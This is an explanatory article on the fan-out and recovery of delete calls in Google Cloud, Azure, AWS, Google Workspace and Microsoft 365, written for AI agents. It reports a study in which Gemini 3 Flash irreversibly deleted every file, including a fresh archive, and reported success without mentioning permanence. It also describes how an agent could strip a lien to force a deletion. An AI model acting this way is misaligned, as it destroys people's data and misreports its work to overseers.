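# Deleting accounts, projects and users in cloud and SaaS platforms: what one call removes, and what an AI agent can know beforehand

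## How one delete call can remove many things

Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and similar companies rent out computing power and storage, known as cloud services, and finished applications, known as software as a service (SaaS), over the internet. Customers keep what they have on these platforms in containers, such as an account, a project, a user, a database record or a code repository. (These are different from the containers engineers use to package programs.) An administrator can delete a container with one command. The platform must then handle the contained resources, meaning anything whose existence depends on the container because it sits inside it, belongs to it or is linked to it. Often the platform deletes those too. For example, Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud put up to 800 instances of most resource types into one "resource group", and deleting the group deletes them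 all. Everything a delete call removes beyond the container it names is called its fan-out.

Fan-out, where one call removes many things, matters more when software makes the call. An agent is a language-model system that carries out a task by calling software tools itself. Suppose a company asks one to clean up a Google Cloud project that nobody seems to use. The agent sends a single request, consisting of the word DELETE and the project's name (for example, projects/415104041262). According to Google Cloud's *Method: projects.delete*, the name is the only parameter and the body of the request must be empty. If the request succeeds, the platform returns an "Operation", an object for tracking a job that may still be running. The older version of the method returns an empty pair of braces. Sending the request again causes no error and changes nothing. Neither the request nor the response lists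 the machines, databases and files that were in the project. In a May 2024 description of its deletion process, Google Cloud calls this a bulk deletion request for all resources tied to the project's number.

### The call and the routes to it

The agent's request is a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model never receives the code behind the tool. It receives the schema, a short formal description of the tool and its inputs, and later the result. If neither mentions the contents of a project, the agent can know about them only from its training, documentation or a further query.

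Tool calls that manage a platform usually reach it through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the platform accepts from other programs. People can use the same functions through an admin console, a website with menus and buttons, or through a command line, where they type instructions as text. Google Cloud offers all of these, as well as servers for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. The console is convenient for someone who deletes a project twice a year, but an engineer who deletes fifty a week would rather use a script.

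On Azure, a layer called Azure Resource Manager receives each request, checks who sent it and whether they have permission, and forwards it to the right service, so a deletion has the same effect however it is requested. The web portal instructions in Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion* include a prompt where the user confirms the deletion, but a program that calls the API directly gets no such prompt.

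### Storage, ownership and links

Vendors use the language of belonging for three relations that behave differently.

The simplest case is deleting a container that holds other resources. According to Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*, every resource except the topmost has exactly one parent, and its lifecycle is tied to that parent. In Azure, each resource similarly belongs to at most one resource group. When a caller deletes the group, Resource Manager determines the order (nested resources, then resources that manage others, then the rest) and issues a separate DELETE for each resource. A Microsoft tutorial recommends the one-line group command as "the safest way" to remove everything in a group, but "safest" there refers to deleting resources in the right order and doesn't mean that the group holds nothing of value.

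Permissions on individual resources do not limit what deleting an Azure resource group removes either. A caller with permission to delete the group needs no separate permission to delete its contents, and can delete them even if the caller's role expressly excludes doing so. An agent whose role excludes deleting a certain database can therefore still delete it by deleting its resource group.

Whether deleting a user also deletes the resources they own depends on who else has a claim to them. Deleting a personal Google account deletes any Google Cloud projects that the account alone owns and that sit outside an organization. A project with several owners survives until the last of them leaves. Projects inside a company's organization belong to the organization, so they remain after the employee who created them leaves. The phrase "her project" therefore doesn't establish whether the project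 would be deleted with her account.

A link connects two records without placing either inside the other. In Microsoft's example, a database has a table of blogs and a table of posts, and each post carries the number of its blog. A database designer can add a cascade to that link, a rule that deleting an item also deletes the items that depend on it. If a program then deletes a blog, the database deletes the blog's posts, even if the program never loaded them. Links can also join things that belong to different people. For example, when GitHub deletes a private repository, it also deletes the private forks (copies) that colleagues made of it. Despite their name, "owner references" in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, link software objects to each other and do not refer to a human owner.

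A single spreadsheet can be stored in a project, owned by a user and linked to a customer record at the same time, so an agent has to check all three relations.

### Five fates

When a container goes, a contained resource can meet any of five fates.

- The platform deletes it with the container, as Azure deletes a virtual machine with its resource group.
- It blocks the deletion: Google Cloud refuses to delete a folder that still holds an active project.
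- The platform detaches it and keeps it. In PostgreSQL's *Dependency Tracking*, part of the manual for a widely used database, dropping a table of products with the CASCADE option removes the rule that ties the orders table to it and leaves the orders table in place.
- It passes to a new owner, as when an office suite hands a departing employee's documents to a manager.
- It stays behind without an owner. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes such "orphan" objects, which remain when a user chooses to delete an owner and leave its dependents.

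Detached and orphaned resources both survive the deletion, and vendors do not always distinguish between them. The difference is whether the resource still needs someone to be responsible for it. An orders table is detached if the products table is deleted, because it works without it. A program that keeps running after its controller is gone may be orphaned, because it may need attention that nobody now gives it.

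The name and format of a delete call are poor guides to what happens to the resources inside. Google Cloud's requests to delete a folder and to delete a project both take one name and an empty body and return an Operation, but only the folder has to be empty first. At CUDO Compute, another cloud vendor, *Delete a project* works only on empty projects. Amazon Web Services refuses to delete a virtual network that still has a gateway. The caller may also learn what blocked a deletion, since the error format of Gcore, also a cloud vendor, has fields for the identifier, type and name of each blocking resource.

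Google's *Standard methods*, a set of rules for people who design APIs, requires a delete request to fail if child resources are present, unless the caller opts in to a cascading delete by setting a field called "force". Google added the explicit rule about refusal in June 2024. The method for deleting a project has no "force" field, but an agent cannot infer from this that the call is safe.

One call can also treat attached items differently. In Anthropic's Claude application, deleting a project permanently removes its documents, files and role assignments, but the call fails with a conflict error if any chats are still attached, according to Anthropic's *プロジェクトの削除* ("Deleting a project"). The outcome can also depend on local configuration, so two customers can send the same request and get opposite results. Dynamics Communities' *Setting Up Table Relationship in Dynamics 365 CE/CRM* explains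 that in Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications, an administrator chooses for a link between two tables whether deleting a record also deletes the linked records, only clears the link or is refused.

### Fan-out as a set

These pieces allow an exact definition. Call a relation "deleting" if the platform responds to the loss of one end by deleting the other. Start with a set that holds only the named container, F₀ = {c}. In each round, add every resource that a deleting relation joins to a member:

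Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ ∪ {r : a deleting relation joins r to some member of Fₖ}

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing to the set. It always stops, because the platform holds finitely many resources and the set only grows. The fan-out is the final set minus the container itself. A resource with several owners is added only when all of them are in the set.

Take an invented company that deletes the account of an employee, Ana. Seven items are in play.

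| Item | Relation | Fate | Enters the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's account | the call names it | deleted | at the start |
| Sandbox project | Ana is its only owner | deleted | round 1 |
| Customer database | stored in the sandbox project | deleted | round 2 |
| Ben's sales report | linked to the database, with a cascade | deleted | round 3 |
| Team project | Ana and Ben own it jointly | detached and kept | never |
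| Budget spreadsheet | Ana owns it | transferred to her manager | never |
| Nightly export job | runs in Ana's name | left behind without an owner | never |

Round 4 adds nothing, so the fan-out is the sandbox project, the database and Ben's report. An agent that only listed what Ana owns would include items that stay and miss items that the call removes. Of the four items connected directly to her account, the call removes only the sandbox project. It also removes the database and the report, which aren't directly connected to her account, so Ben loses a report even though he didn't request any deletion. If the database had a lock, which is a blocking relation, and the platform checked for locks before it began, the call would fail and remove nothing.

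*On Multiple Semantics for Declarative Database Repairs* (Gilad, Deutch and Roy, 2020) shows that even a complete list of deletion rules may not determine which records are deleted. Its example deletes a research funder from a small academic database. The rules then call for deleting the authors it funded, their papers, the records of who wrote what, and a citation between the papers. Applying every rule to the original data, and deleting only at the end, removes seven more records. Deleting in rounds removes six, because the citation rule applies only while the authorship records exist, and by then they are gone. Deleting one record at a time, in the order that removes the fewest, removes four. If the aim is only to leave no rule violated, it is enough to delete the two records that link the authors to the funder.

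The procedure for Ana's account matches the count of seven because it never withdraws a reason for deletion once it has found one. Real systems differ in details such as the order in which they run triggers (rules that fire on a change). Gilad and colleagues report that when several triggers apply at once, MySQL runs them by default in order of creation and PostgreSQL in alphabetical order. The order makes no difference for the simple cascades in the table, but it matters when a rule depends on something that another rule deletes.

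Engineers often refer instead to an action's "blast radius", which is a different measure. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), a paper on automated repair of online services, calculates it by taking every service within three steps of the target, multiplying its share of traffic by the estimated probability that it will be affected, and adding up the results. The paper stops at three steps because a pilot study found less than 2 per cent of the observed degradation beyond that point. This cut-off suits disturbances that weaken with distance, but a record ten cascades away from the original deletion is removed as completely as the first.

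Fan-out includes only the resources the platform will remove, so it can understate the damage by leaving out resources that survive but stop working. PostgreSQL's manual gives the example of a function that looks up notes in a table of colours. The function's instructions are stored as plain text, which PostgreSQL does not analyse for dependencies, so dropping the table leaves the function in place, but the next attempt to run it produces an error. If the function had been written in the newer SQL-standard style, PostgreSQL would have recorded the dependency and enforced it.

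### Removal and recovery

Many platforms delete in two steps. Soft deletion makes an item unusable, but someone can still restore it during a recovery period. After permanent deletion, the customer can no longer get the item back, even if the vendor still holds traces of it. Google Cloud, in its text of May 2024, describes an internal recovery period of up to 30 days and allows itself about 180 days to erase the data from all its systems, including backups.

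Google's *Soft delete*, a companion to its rules on delete methods, describes a delete call that marks a resource as deleted without removing it, and an "undelete" call that reverses the mark. The resource should have a purge_time field, and the API's documentation should tell users when the final removal happens. Since April 2026 the guidance has also included an "expunge" call that deletes a resource immediately and permanently and requires its own permission. Listings omit soft-deleted items unless the caller asks for them, so an agent that checks its work by listing what remains may see the same empty result whether the items are recoverable or permanently gone.

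A recovery period does not reduce the number of items a delete call removes. Ben's report is missing from tomorrow's meeting even if an administrator could bring it back next week. A container and its contents can also differ in whether they can be restored. Azure cannot recover a deleted resource group, but it may be able to restore some of the resources that were in it, if their type supports soft deletion and, for some types, if someone had configured it beforehand. Under Google's guidance, a soft delete returns the resource marked as deleted, while an ordinary delete returns an empty response. An agent can therefore learn from the response that the container is recoverable, but not what else was deleted with it.

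*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, includes a test case in which the scope of a deletion was explicit and only recovery was in question. The instruction began with archiving a copy of one file and ended with permanently deleting every file and folder under a documents directory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted them all, including the archive folder it had just made, and reported success without mentioning that the deletion could not be undone.

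## Shutting down a cloud project

Google Cloud calls deleting a project "shutting down" the project. The platform switches the project off on the day of the request, keeps most of its contents for 30 days and then deletes them. An owner who acts in time can undo much of a shutdown, but some contents may be deleted before the 30 days end, and the project's status doesn't show which ones.

### From request to deletion

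Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, as it read in June 2026, covers what the customer sees. Google Cloud's May 2024 account of its deletion process covers the signals that pass between its internal systems. Together they give this sequence:

1. Someone requests the shutdown. Google Cloud accepts the request only if the project's state is ACTIVE. It changes the state to DELETE_REQUESTED, and the project stops working.
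2. Google Cloud looks up the project's unique number and broadcasts a suspension signal to every product that holds something under that number. Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, suspends its operations for the project. Bigtable, a database service, puts the relevant tables into an internal recovery period.
3. Google Cloud disconnects the billing account. It emails the user who made the request and anyone the company has listed as a technical contact.
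4. For 30 days, a project owner can restore the project.
5. When the 30 days are over, Google Cloud broadcasts a second signal to the same products, which begin to delete everything tied to the number.
6. Google Cloud waits for the products to acknowledge the second signal, and repeats it if necessary. The acknowledgements complete the deletion.

Each product finds its own resources by the project number, so the call also affects resources that everyone has forgotten. Google mentions no notice to the colleagues or customers who use what the project runs. When an agent makes the request through an account whose mail nobody reads, only the technical contacts will learn of the shutdown by email, if the company has listed any.

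The final steps can take longer than 30 days. According to Google's *Create, shut down, and restore projects*, a project with billing set up may not disappear completely until the billing cycle ends, the next bill arrives and Google successfully charges the customer. Google also allows itself six months to erase all copies of the data, and deletion from its active systems generally takes about two months from the request. None of these delays gives the customer more time to restore the project. For Cloud Storage, its file storage service, Google also destroys encryption keys, which makes files unreadable before they are overwritten, even in backups that still exist.

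### A mistake noticed on day 10

Restoring a project returns it to its earlier state, with several exceptions. Google Cloud warns that Cloud Storage resources may be deleted after 7 days, and that Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs, also deletes resources "much sooner" than 30 days. Each product can set its own recovery period, as long as it fits Google's overall timetable.

Restored resources may not work immediately. Services can take up to 36 hours to recover, and OAuth clients, the registrations that let an application sign people in with their Google accounts, can take 1 to 3 days. Someone must also relink the billing account manually, and the platform may not accept the link for a few hours. Some services may need to be restarted.

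Suppose an agent shuts down a project on day 0 because it looks unused. The project runs an internal ordering tool with three virtual machines, two storage buckets of invoices, and a Pub/Sub queue that holds orders until a program processes them. On day 10, someone in the accounts department tries to open an invoice and can't. The owner still has 20 days to restore the project.

| Part of the project | What Google documents | Likely position on day 10 |
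|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | most resources are recoverable for 30 days | probably recoverable, perhaps with a manual restart |
| Storage buckets | resources may go after 7 days | possibly gone, in whole or in part |
| Pub/Sub queue | resources go "much sooner" than 30 days | probably gone |
| Sign-in for the tool | 1 to 3 days to work again after restoration | probably back by day 13 |
| Billing link | not restored automatically | the owner can make a new one |

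If the owner restores the project on day 10, most services should be working by late on day 11 and sign-in by day 13. The tool may then be running without its invoices or its waiting orders. If the owner had restored it on day 6, the invoices would probably have been safe, but the orders might already have been lost, since Google gives no figure for Pub/Sub.

Google also doesn't specify whether a bucket can come back empty, with its name and settings intact, or whether a queue's configuration outlasts its messages. It says that "dependencies" between resources affect whether recovery succeeds, but doesn't describe them. A virtual machine that reads its settings from a lost bucket might therefore return but still fail to start the tool. According to Google's help page, the shutdown will "terminate" virtual machines, while according to the May 2024 account, Compute Engine only suspends its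 operations. The general rule that restoration returns a project to its earlier state suggests that the machines and their disks survive.

The command "gcloud projects describe" returns DELETE_REQUESTED on day 10, just as it did on day 1, so the project's status would not help the agent here. Google's sample output also shows the project's name, identifiers, parent folder and creation date, but not its buckets, its queue or the date of permanent deletion. An agent that took DELETE_REQUESTED to mean that everything is still recoverable would be wrong about the invoices if Cloud Storage had removed them on day 7.

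An agent may also be able to delete a project but not restore it, because Google Cloud uses separate permissions for the two actions. Once the project is fully deleted, nobody can use its ID again, even if the company has copies of everything, so any program or script that refers to the old ID needs changing. Google advises customers who want to keep an ID to delete the resources inside the project instead of the project itself.

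### Whether the charges stop

Companies often shut down projects to save money, and Google's documentation is inconsistent about when the charges stop. *Delete and restore projects* first says that a shutdown "stops all billing and resource usage", and the help page also says it stops all billing. But further down in *Delete and restore projects*, Google warns that projects may continue to incur charges until the current billing cycle ends, and advises customers to disable billing manually before the shutdown.

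It is unclear from the two pages whether the statements conflict. Both could be true if a shutdown stops new usage while charges for earlier usage continue to arrive. But "continue to incur" suggests new charges, and disabling billing beforehand would do little about existing debt. Google Cloud also says that shutting down a project with active committed use discounts, which give a lower price in return for a promise to keep using a service, can cause unexpected billing problems or cancel the discounts.

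Oracle databases offered inside Google's cloud, under the name Oracle Database@Google Cloud, are an exception. According to Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources*, updated in July 2026, billing for these resources continues throughout the recovery period, which can last up to 30 days. Oracle's *Deleting Google Cloud Projects* confirms this and adds that applications can't reach the databases during that time because Google suspends network access.

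The customer can avoid this by deleting the Oracle resources before the project, as Oracle recommends. But that deletion is permanent. An agent told to reduce costs would have to choose between paying for another month and losing the chance to recover the databases, and it couldn't tell from that instruction which the company would prefer. After restoring a project that still has its Oracle databases, the owner must also reconnect it to the billing account that carries the Oracle entitlement, or the databases will remain inaccessible in Google's console.

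### Liens and other obstacles

A lien prevents a Google Cloud project from being deleted until someone removes the lien. An administrator can add one and record the reason. Google Cloud also adds some automatically. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* gives the example of a project whose service accounts (the identities that programs use to sign in) may be attached to resources in other projects. Projects that share their network with other projects or have Oracle resources also have liens.

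A lien placed because of a service account or shared network protects people outside the project. Deleting the project could cause programs elsewhere to lose their identity or network connection, even though the delete call doesn't name the service account or the network. An agent that finds such a lien therefore knows that the deletion could cause harm outside the project. For a shared network, Google Cloud's *Deprovision Shared VPC* instructs the administrator to detach every project that uses the network and then turn sharing off, after which Google Cloud removes the lien automatically. An agent that deleted the lien directly would skip the step in which someone deals with the dependent projects.

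Google says the Oracle lien is on the project, whereas Oracle says Google adds a lien to every Oracle resource and the owner removes each one. Google's account fits its general description of liens better, since its commands attach them to projects. An agent can check by listing the project's liens, which requires only permission to view the project.

A project lien can only block deletion of the project itself, so it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the buckets and virtual machines inside one at a time. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* warns that anyone with the older, basic project owner role can remove a lien and then delete the project. An agent with that role could remove the lien with one extra call if it treated the refusal to delete as a fault to fix. Google suggests requiring approval from several people before anyone receives permission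 to remove a lien. Viewing and changing liens require different permissions, so a company can also let an agent see liens without letting it remove them.

An automatic lien can also be hard to remove even when someone has a good reason to remove it. *Cannot delete project due to Dialogflow V1 agent lien*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a project locked by an outdated version of Dialogflow, Google's chatbot service. The user tried to remove the lien from the command line and got a "permission denied" error. This is one person's account, but it shows that a lien doesn't always mean that somebody wants to keep the project.

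Things other than liens can also block deletion. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting project deletion*, in its August 2026 version, lists Cloud Endpoints, a service for managing APIs. If a project contains an endpoint, the delete call fails with the message "active child resource" and the name of the service concerned. An agent that tries a deletion to find out whether a project is empty could be misled, because Google treats endpoints as child resources for this purpose, but a project full of virtual machines and invoices gives no such error.

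Google Cloud also doesn't allow users to directly delete a "management project", which it uses to manage the applications in a folder. It recommends turning off application management for the folder, which automatically deletes the project. The command for this contains "update" and names the folder, so a safety filter that searches for "delete" or the project's name would miss it.

### Azure and AWS

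Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) handle the same kind of deletion differently. In Azure, the relevant containers are the resource group and the subscription, which holds resource groups and is the unit of billing. The nearest AWS equivalent to a Google Cloud project is an account.

| | Google Cloud project | Azure resource group | Azure subscription | AWS account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effect | services stop and data becomes inaccessible | Azure starts deleting resources | machines stop and storage becomes read-only | customer loses access to services |
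| Must the customer empty it first? | no, with exceptions such as endpoints | no, but locks and backup data must go | only to delete it by hand | no |
| Time to restore the container | 30 days | none | usually up to 90 days | 90 days, if the customer pays on time |
| Contents with a different deadline | Cloud Storage, Pub/Sub | depends on the type of resource | depends on the type of resource | registered domain names |

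Deleting a resource group is the most abrupt of the four. Google Cloud suspends the whole project before deleting most of its contents, but Azure starts deleting right away, resource by resource, in the order already described. According to Microsoft, Azure Resource Manager checks after each deletion whether the resource still exists. A 404 ("not found") reply counts as success. If the resource is still there, Resource Manager recreates it. Resource Manager retries deletions that fail because of a temporary fault, by default for 15 minutes. A failure partway through could leave some resources in place after others have been deleted.

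Azure may refuse to delete a resource group if a resource outside it depends on one inside. In Microsoft's example, a virtual network can't be deleted while a virtual machine in another group uses it. Microsoft does not list every connection that has this effect. It also describes a web app that connects to a database in a different group, but an agent can't tell from these descriptions whether that connection would stop Azure from deleting the database's group.

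Azure's locks are broader than Google's liens. An administrator can place a "cannot-delete" lock on a single resource or a whole group, and Azure services sometimes add locks themselves. However, Microsoft notes that a cannot-delete lock on a group also stops Azure from clearing old entries from the group's deployment history, and new deployments fail once that history reaches 800 entries. A company that locked every group to guard against agents would need another way to clear the history.

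After a mistaken deletion, the customer can ask Microsoft support whether any individual resources are recoverable. Microsoft asks for each one's ID, type and name. These details may be hard to reconstruct afterwards, so an agent improves the chances of recovery by saving a list before the deletion, when they are easy to collect.

An Azure subscription gives more time. The customer first cancels it, which stops the billing, shuts down the virtual machines and releases their temporary network addresses. Storage becomes read-only, so the accounts department in the earlier example could still open its invoices, but nobody could add new ones. According to the Azure in China edition of Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, Microsoft keeps the data for 30 to 90 days and automatically deletes the subscription 90 days after cancellation. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure subscription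 states* gives a wider range of 1 to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription. An agent that doesn't know the type should not assume it has 90 days.

A customer can delete the subscription sooner, but only after deleting everything in it. Editions of Microsoft's documentation give different waiting times before this option appears. The China edition gives 3 days, or 7 for subscriptions sold through partners. The worldwide edition of April 2024 gives 7 days in one paragraph and "at least 15 minutes" in another. A subscription may also contain resources of hidden types, which block deletion but appear in the portal only if the user chooses to show them. If a customer asks Microsoft's support staff to remove the subscription, the period for reversing the decision drops to seven days.

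Customers on pay-as-you-go rates can reactivate a cancelled Azure subscription themselves, but others must contact support. Microsoft expects most resources to resume without further action, but recommends checking them. Some software subscriptions bought through Azure don't end with the Azure subscription, and the customer must cancel those separately.

A standalone AWS account is harder for an agent to close by accident. According to a May 2026 version of AWS's guide, only the root user, the sign-in with full control of the account, can close it, and only through the website. There is no API call for it. An agent that works in a web browser might still be able to close the account if someone had given it the root user's password.

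Many companies instead group their accounts into an organization, and a program can close those "member" accounts through the API. AWS lets a company close 10 per cent of its member accounts in any 30 days, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. An agent working through the wrong list could therefore close 10 of a company's 60 member accounts, a sixth of the total, before the limit stopped it. The pages that describe how to delete the other three containers don't document a limit of this kind.

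When an AWS account closes, other accounts that had permission to use its services should lose that access, although the closure can take several hours to reach every region and service. During the 90-day "post-closure period" that follows, the customer can sign in to see old bills or contact support, but can't reach any content without reopening the account. AWS then deletes the content, except for "trails" that users had set up in CloudTrail, its activity log, which can continue to record events unless someone explicitly deletes them.

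A closed AWS account can be reopened for 90 days only if AWS receives any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. AWS sends the final bill the following month, so if an account closes on 15 January, the bill arrives in early February and is due by 14 February. If an agent closed the account and nobody at the company was watching for the invoice, the chance to reopen it could end after 30 days. Reopening has become easier in other respects, and by October 2026 the AWS console had a button for it. Services may take up to 24 hours to return, and their charges start again.

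Some charges continue after a shutdown. Customers still receive invoices for reserved capacity until the reservation expires, and AWS doesn't cancel subscriptions to Marketplace software.

A customer can lose domain names, the addresses used for websites and email, well before losing the account. AWS sends daily emails for up to five days and then suspends the domain. If the domain was registered through AWS's own registrar, AWS deletes it after another 30 days. If the customer reopens the account on day 60, the machines and files should return, but AWS may only be able to tell the customer that the domain was deleted and might be recoverable.

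AWS has also begun to offer containers called "projects", so far to a limited number of customers. As of August 2026, AWS applies the same 90-day period to them but allows 60 days for payment instead of 30. An agent told to shut down a "project" therefore needs to know which platform it is working on, because the recovery period is 30 days at Google and 90 days at AWS.

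## Deleting a user who owns mail and files

In an office suite such as Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, a user account owns the person's mailbox, files and calendars, and often automations that run in their name. These are easier to overlook than the contents of a cloud project, because a user account can look like little more than a name and a password. Colleagues rely on the files and automations and may not know whose account they belong to. When the person leaves, someone deletes the account to close a security gap or free a licence, and anything that hasn't been transferred to a new owner is deleted with it.

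Deleting a user can remove files that colleagues use, depending partly on where the files are stored. Suppose two people write a budget together in Google Workspace. If they keep it in a shared drive, the organization owns it, and it remains when either of them leaves. If one of them created it in My Drive, her personal storage, and shared it with the other, her account owns it, and Google deletes it with her account unless someone transfers it first. A colleague who only opens the file may not notice where it is stored.

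### The choices in Google's admin console

According to Google's help page on deleting users, a super administrator who clicks "Delete user" chooses whether to transfer the user's data. To transfer it, they name a new owner and tick what to move: Drive files, the main calendar, and reports in Data Studio. Administrators with fewer privileges only tick boxes to confirm that they understand the impact, so they must make any transfers beforehand.

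Google's comparison of ways to preserve a former employee's data lists transfer during deletion as an option for Drive and Calendar, but not for Gmail, Chat, Contacts, Keep notes or Voice. An administrator who wants to keep data from any of those services has to export or copy it before deleting the user.

If the super administrator chooses a transfer, Google suspends the account until the transfer finishes, then deletes the account and emails the new owner. If the transfer fails, Google stops the deletion, leaves the data untouched and shows an error. So the company can't lose the files because of a failed transfer in the console.

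Folders make the transfer less predictable. The super administrator can tick a box to include files that the user shared with nobody. If they leave it unticked, Google may still transfer a private file in a shared folder. If a shared file is in a private folder, Google may transfer the file without the folder. The new owner then can't find the file by browsing and has to search for "is:unorganized owner:me". An agent that checked the transfer by browsing the new owner's folders could wrongly conclude that files were missing.

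The departing user's folders may also contain files that colleagues own, and Google doesn't delete these. For 20 days, the owners and anyone else with access can find them only through search. Google then moves each file to its owner's My Drive.

A company has 20 days to restore a deleted user, along with mail, the main calendar and any Drive files that nobody transferred. Only a super administrator can do this in Google's console, according to Google's *Restore a recently deleted user*, and the company needs an available licence of the right type. Restoration usually takes up to 24 hours but occasionally takes 5 days. If the company has since given the user's email address to somebody else, it must first free the address. If the company wants only the files, Google's *Restore a deleted user's Drive files* advises restoring the user, transferring the files and deleting the user again.

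Companies that use Google Vault, an archive for legal and compliance purposes, may not have 20 days to recover a deleted user's data. Vault's retention rules stop applying to the data when the user is deleted, so Google can purge it immediately. Restoring the user doesn't bring purged data back. If the data is on litigation hold, which preserves evidence for a legal case, Google refuses to delete the user until an administrator lifts the hold.

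If the company signed up for Google's services by verifying an email address instead of an internet domain, the console offers to "remove" the user, and Google converts the account into a personal one. The former employee keeps any files that nobody transferred, and the company can no longer manage those files. An agent that treated this as an ordinary deletion could leave the former employee with confidential documents.

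Deleting a user doesn't always save money. On Google's annual plan, the company still pays for the same number of licences after the deletion, although it can give the freed licence to someone else. Google advises companies that need a user's data not to delete the account to save the cost of a licence, and it offers a separate licence for archived users. An administrator can also suspend the account, which keeps the data but stops the person from signing in.

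### The same deletion through the API

A program can delete a Workspace user with a single request to Google's Directory API. Google Cloud's *Method: users.delete* lists one parameter, which identifies the user, and requires an empty request body. The method has no field for a new owner and no option to suspend the account while a transfer runs. Google's deletion method for SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across services, also requires an empty body. Either call deletes the account whether or not anyone has saved the files.

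An agent can transfer data through a separate service, the Data Transfer API. As Google describes it, the agent looks up both users' identifiers, specifies which applications' data to move, and starts the transfer with a call named "insert". Google's *Data Transfer API overview* warns that not every Workspace application supports this, so the agent should first request the list of those that do. It can then check the transfer's status, and should wait for the transfer to finish before deleting the user, because the delete method, unlike the console, doesn't stop when a transfer fails.

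The guide for developers gives little warning of this. Google's *Manage user accounts* says that a deleted user can no longer sign in, and refers readers to the administrator help centre for more information. To learn what happens to the files, an agent would have to follow that link to a page written for people who use the console.

An agent can also delete the wrong account because Google accepts the user's main email address, their unique ID or an alias (an extra address for the same account) as the parameter. Suppose a company has made "invoices@" an alias for its payroll manager and asks an agent to delete the "invoices@" account because nobody uses that address. If the agent passes the alias to the delete method, Google deletes the payroll manager's account, including her mail and files.

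A matching "undelete" call can restore the user within 20 days of deletion if the account meets Google's conditions. It accepts only the user's unique ID, so an agent that deleted the user by email address still needs the ID to restore them. The agent can save the ID before deleting the user or find it afterwards in the list of recently deleted users.

### Calendars and meetings

People often create additional calendars, for example to show when team members are on holiday. Google calls these secondary calendars. Until recently, they could outlast their owner's account, and Google regularly assigned ownerless ones to another person who had permission to change and share them. Google announced in *An update on secondary calendar lifecycle changes and a new API* (2026) that it would stop doing this for Workspace accounts on 5 October 2026 and instead permanently delete secondary calendars with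 their owner's account.

Google had planned the change for 27 April but postponed it for Workspace after customers asked for better tools. It kept the April date for personal accounts. The October change may take up to 15 days to reach everyone, so two companies that delete a user on the same day in October could get different results.

Google's help page on deleting users still gives the date of the planned change as "early 2026". It lists "Shared calendars the user owns" among the things Google doesn't delete, with a note about the change below the list. An agent that retrieved only the list could conclude that the team's holiday calendar would survive the deletion. The University of Michigan's *U-M Google Spring 2026 Summary* (2026) gives the October date and tells people to transfer their secondary calendars before they leave.

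Ticking "Calendar" when deleting a user transfers only events from the user's main calendar. An administrator must move secondary calendars separately, and can't do so once Google has deleted the owner. In June, Google (2026) began to release an API call that transfers individual calendars without asking the recipient to confirm, so an agent could move them without waiting for a colleague.

Deleting a user can also leave their meetings in other people's calendars without an organizer who can change or cancel them, according to Google's *Cancel or transfer events or secondary calendars before deleting a user*. These meetings may keep rooms booked. An administrator can transfer future meetings that aren't private and have at least one guest or booked resource, such as a room. Google cancels private future meetings and doesn't transfer past events.

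A company can also set Google to cancel a deleted user's future meetings after 21 days. Google doesn't notify the guests, so a weekly meeting could carry on for three weeks and then disappear from their calendars without explanation.

### Mailboxes and OneDrive

Microsoft 365 keeps mail in Exchange Online and personal files in OneDrive. Deleting a user affects both, but on different timetables.

The account itself, held in Microsoft's Entra ID directory, can be recovered for 30 days. Restoring it requires at least the User Administrator role, according to Microsoft's *Restore or remove a recently deleted user*. Microsoft also restores the user's licences, even if the company has none to spare, whereas Google won't restore a user unless a licence is available. After the 30 days, nobody can restore the account, including Microsoft's support staff. An administrator can also delete it permanently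 before then, so an agent that emptied the list of deleted users to tidy up would make those users unrecoverable.

If a company copies its accounts into Entra ID from an on-premises directory, the next synchronization may restore a deleted user who is still in that directory. An agent that doesn't know this might find the user back the next morning, conclude that its call had failed, and send it again.

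Mailboxes normally have a 30-day recovery period too, but Microsoft's *Delete or restore user mailboxes in Exchange Online* is inconsistent about when it begins. One passage says that Microsoft permanently deletes the account and mailbox 30 days after the user is deleted. Another counts the 30 days from when the account is permanently deleted, which could leave the mailbox recoverable until day 60. The second rule may apply only when an administrator permanently deletes the account early. For example, if the account were permanently deleted on day 5, the mailbox would be recoverable until day 35. An agent should rely on only 30 days from the user's deletion, but an administrator who discovers the loss later should still check the list of soft-deleted mailboxes.

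OneDrive gives the company more time. According to Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion*, the default process works like this:

1. On day 0, someone deletes the user, which starts the OneDrive retention period. Microsoft gives the user's manager access to the files and sends the manager an email.
2. On day 23, Microsoft sends the manager a reminder that seven days remain.
3. On day 30, Microsoft moves the OneDrive to a recycle bin. Colleagues can no longer open files that the user shared with them.
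4. For another 93 days, until day 123, an administrator can restore the OneDrive with PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. Microsoft then deletes it permanently.

The dates are approximate because the clean-up job may not run immediately. An administrator can also change the initial 30-day period for the whole company, so an agent that reads "30 days by default" still needs to check the company's setting.

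A manager gets access only if Entra ID lists them as the user's manager. Otherwise, Microsoft gives access to a secondary owner, if the company has named one. If there is neither, or the company has turned off automatic access, nobody gets access or a warning. An agent can reduce this risk by checking, before it deletes the user, whether Entra ID lists a manager who still works there.

In Microsoft's admin centre, an administrator can decide what to do with a user's licences, email and OneDrive when deleting the user. Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365, doesn't offer these choices in its delete call, which Microsoft specifies as having no request body and no response content. But any deletion from Entra ID starts the OneDrive process, so the user's manager should still get access to the OneDrive after a Graph call if the company's settings allow it.

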